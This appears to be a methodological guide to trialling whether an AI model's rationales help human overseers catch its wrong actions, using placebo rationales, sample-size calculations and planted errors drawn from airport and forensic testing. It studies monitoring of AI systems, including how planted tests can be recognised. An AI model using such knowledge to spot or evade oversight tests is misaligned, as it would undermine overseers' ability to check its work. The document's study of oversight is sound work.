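The three kinds of rationale should have similar lengths and tones. Lukassen and colleagues limited their explanations to six bullet points and 200 words before shuffling them. An organisation should shuffle rationales only among similar actions, because a rationale for changing a font would look absurd beside a plan to delete a table. The empty text must not promise anything about the result, such as the nutrition app's claim that its recommendation would work best.

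Waiting time can also differ between arms. In the hiring experiment from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who saw no reasoning watched a loading animation for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. Without the animation, they could have decided sooner than everyone else.

### The decision rule

The organisation should write down what it will do with each result before it sees any data.

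| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model's own rationale does not beat both placebos on discrimination | Do not count the rationale as a safeguard |
| Either placebo raises acceptance of wrong actions compared with no rationale | Withhold rationales until the overseer has recorded a first judgment |

The model's own rationale beats a placebo only if its discrimination score is higher by a statistically significant margin. An unclear result counts as a failure because an organisation that wants to rely on the rationales as a safeguard should have evidence that they work. Such a result would not prove that the rationales are useless.

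The organisation should check that its model's rationales help overseers more than placebos do, and also more than showing no rationale. Suppose discrimination is 20 points with the placebos, 30 with the model's own rationales and 35 with none. The model's rationales help more than the placebos, but overseers would do better without either.

Both parts of the rule can apply at once, as in the invented three-arm example. The real explanations there would count as a safeguard, but overseers should still decide before reading any explanation, because the placebos raised acceptance of wrong recommendations. A model that usually gives informative reasons will sometimes give an empty one, and the overseer won't know in advance when.

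Asking overseers to decide before they see the rationale may not help those who can't judge an action unaided, so the organisation should test this delay in the same way before adopting it.

### How many overseers the trial needs

Suppose the organisation wants to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong actions from 55% with a placebo to 40% with the model's own rationale. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

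Judgments per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.55 and p₂ is 0.40. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. The term in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance. The result is 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 judgments of wrong actions per arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgments.

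This assumes that every judgment is independent. In practice, a lenient overseer will approve many wrong actions and a strict one few, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than ten from different people. The correction is:

Design effect = 1 + (wrong cases per overseer − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar two judgments by the same person tend to be. If it is 0.1 and each overseer judges 10 wrong actions, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each arm then needs 170 × 1.9 = 323 judgments of wrong actions, which takes 33 overseers, or 132 across all four arms.

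The correction can be much larger. *Improving hand hygiene of young children with a digital intervention* assigned whole day-care centres to each version of its trial. With about 30 children per centre and a correlation of 0.102 within centres, the required sample rose from 31 children to 123.

Giving each overseer more wrong cases reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns:

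| Wrong cases per overseer | Design effect | Judgments per arm | Overseers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 493 | 25 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 833 | 21 |

With a correlation of 0.1, each arm would need at least 17 overseers no matter how many cases they reviewed, because adding cases doesn't reduce the differences between people.

These figures are for acceptance of wrong actions. Discrimination also depends on how often overseers accept right actions, which adds uncertainty. If overseers approve 85% of the 30 right actions in both arms, detecting the same 15-point difference in discrimination takes up to 44 overseers per arm. An organisation that wants to apply the whole decision rule should plan for 44 per arm.

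Few organisations can spare 176 overseers. A smaller one could show each person all four versions instead. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009) explain in *Design effect in multicenter studies* that clustering can increase a study's power as well as reduce it. If everyone sees every version, each person's leniency or strictness affects all the versions equally, and the design effect falls to roughly 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Comparing wrong acceptances would then require about 62 overseers in total with 10 wrong cases each, or 16 with 40 each. The drawback is that seeing one version may change how people read the next.

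The analysis should also allow for some cases being harder than others. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* used a statistical model that accounted for the difficulty of each text and for repeated decisions by the same person. Its experiment included 14,789 judgments from 1,277 people in seven groups.

### Seeded errors in live work

A quarter of the actions in this four-arm trial are wrong, far more than a good model would get wrong at work. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The trial can still compare kinds of rationale, but it will probably underestimate how often overseers miss mistakes in their normal work.

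To measure that, the organisation can plant known errors among the real actions that overseers review. Airports have done something similar for years, using software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these fake threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system was set to put one in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

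Screeners who caught more fake threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. A fake-threat score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some fake images look unrealistic, which may be part of the reason. An organisation should likewise expect its overseers to do somewhat worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

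Each screener had to be tested on about 100 fake threats for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the formula Buser and colleagues used, 10 fake threats would give a reliability of only about 0.19. Ten wrong cases per person are therefore enough to compare large study arms, but far too few to rate individuals. If an overseer reviews 50 actions a day and 2% are planted errors, they see one planted error a day, so collecting 100 results takes 100 working days.

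The airport figures also imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between two judgments by the same screener. If overseers were as alike as these screeners, comparing wrong acceptances would take 21 overseers per arm instead of 33. A small pilot would give the organisation a better estimate of this correlation for its own staff.

### Do planted errors make people more careful?

Planting errors may change the behaviour being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters on a screen. Adding trials that always contained a target raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, the students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the added trials. An organisation that plants only faulty deletions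 may therefore make its overseers better at catching faulty deletions but not security holes.

Planted errors can also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Chen and Howe added fake targets to a simulated breast-screening task, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more of the real targets than under the usual system of two readers, but also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. An organisation should therefore count how many correct actions its overseers reject, as well as how many planted errors they catch.

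Any extra care prompted by an occasional planted error may fade quickly. In the coding study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Protecting staff and live systems

A planted error must never take effect. At the airport, the system immediately notifies the screener if the threat was fake, and the screener then has to examine the bag again without the fake image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon. A company could run planted actions in a copy of its database, with a separate program blocking them from the real one. If a planted error replaces part of a real action, the overseer should review the original action afterwards. The company should also keep the overseer's judgments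 from these tests out of any data it uses to train the model.

Forensic laboratories face the same problem. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), staff in Houston submitted 973 fake cases, with invented suspects and evidence, through the normal police channels. They used a local fingerprint database and an internal check on DNA profiles to keep the suspects out of national records. Analysts finished 901 of the cases during the study and recognised 51 as tests. Some had suspiciously neat handwriting, and one included a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Reviewers could recognise a planted software error just as easily, for example from an odd file name or timestamp.

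Sham rationales mislead overseers about what the model wrote, so they should accompany only archived cases or planted errors, never a real action that someone is responsible for approving. Before the trial, the organisation should tell staff that some rationales may not belong to the case they are reading, and ask for their consent. Afterwards, it should show them which rationales were sham and which actions were wrong, and discuss what they missed.

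The test results should not be used to discipline anyone. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals, and reaching that level took an average of 214 fake threats per screener.

### What if overseers know about the placebos?

One objection to telling people about the placebos is that they will read every rationale more carefully. The trial would then underestimate how strongly placebos affect people who have had no warning. Forensic researchers similarly worry that announced tests may inflate accuracy, according to *Blind testing in firearms*.

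The comparison between arms remains fair if everyone gets the same warning. If placebos still raise acceptance of wrong actions after people know about them, the organisation has an even stronger reason to withhold rationales at first. If the effect disappears, the warning itself may be an easy remedy. The organisation could keep the warning in place by continuing to attach sham rationales to some of its planted errors.

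To find out whether the warning is responsible, the organisation could warn a random half of each arm and tell the other half only that it will explain some details of the exercise afterwards. This comparison needs a large trial, because detecting a 15-point change in the placebo effect takes about four times as many people as detecting a 15-point placebo effect.

A warning should have to pass the same test as a rationale, which is whether it makes people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a 400-person experiment with three measures against overreliance, including a standing disclaimer and highlights on uncertain words. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve people's decisions about when to rely on the AI.

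The Houston laboratory kept its analysts looking for fake cases by giving a coffee-shop gift card to those who correctly identified one and charging a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts also had to give their reasons. An organisation could offer a similar reward to overseers who flag an empty or mismatched rationale, whether the organisation planted it or the model wrote it unprompted.
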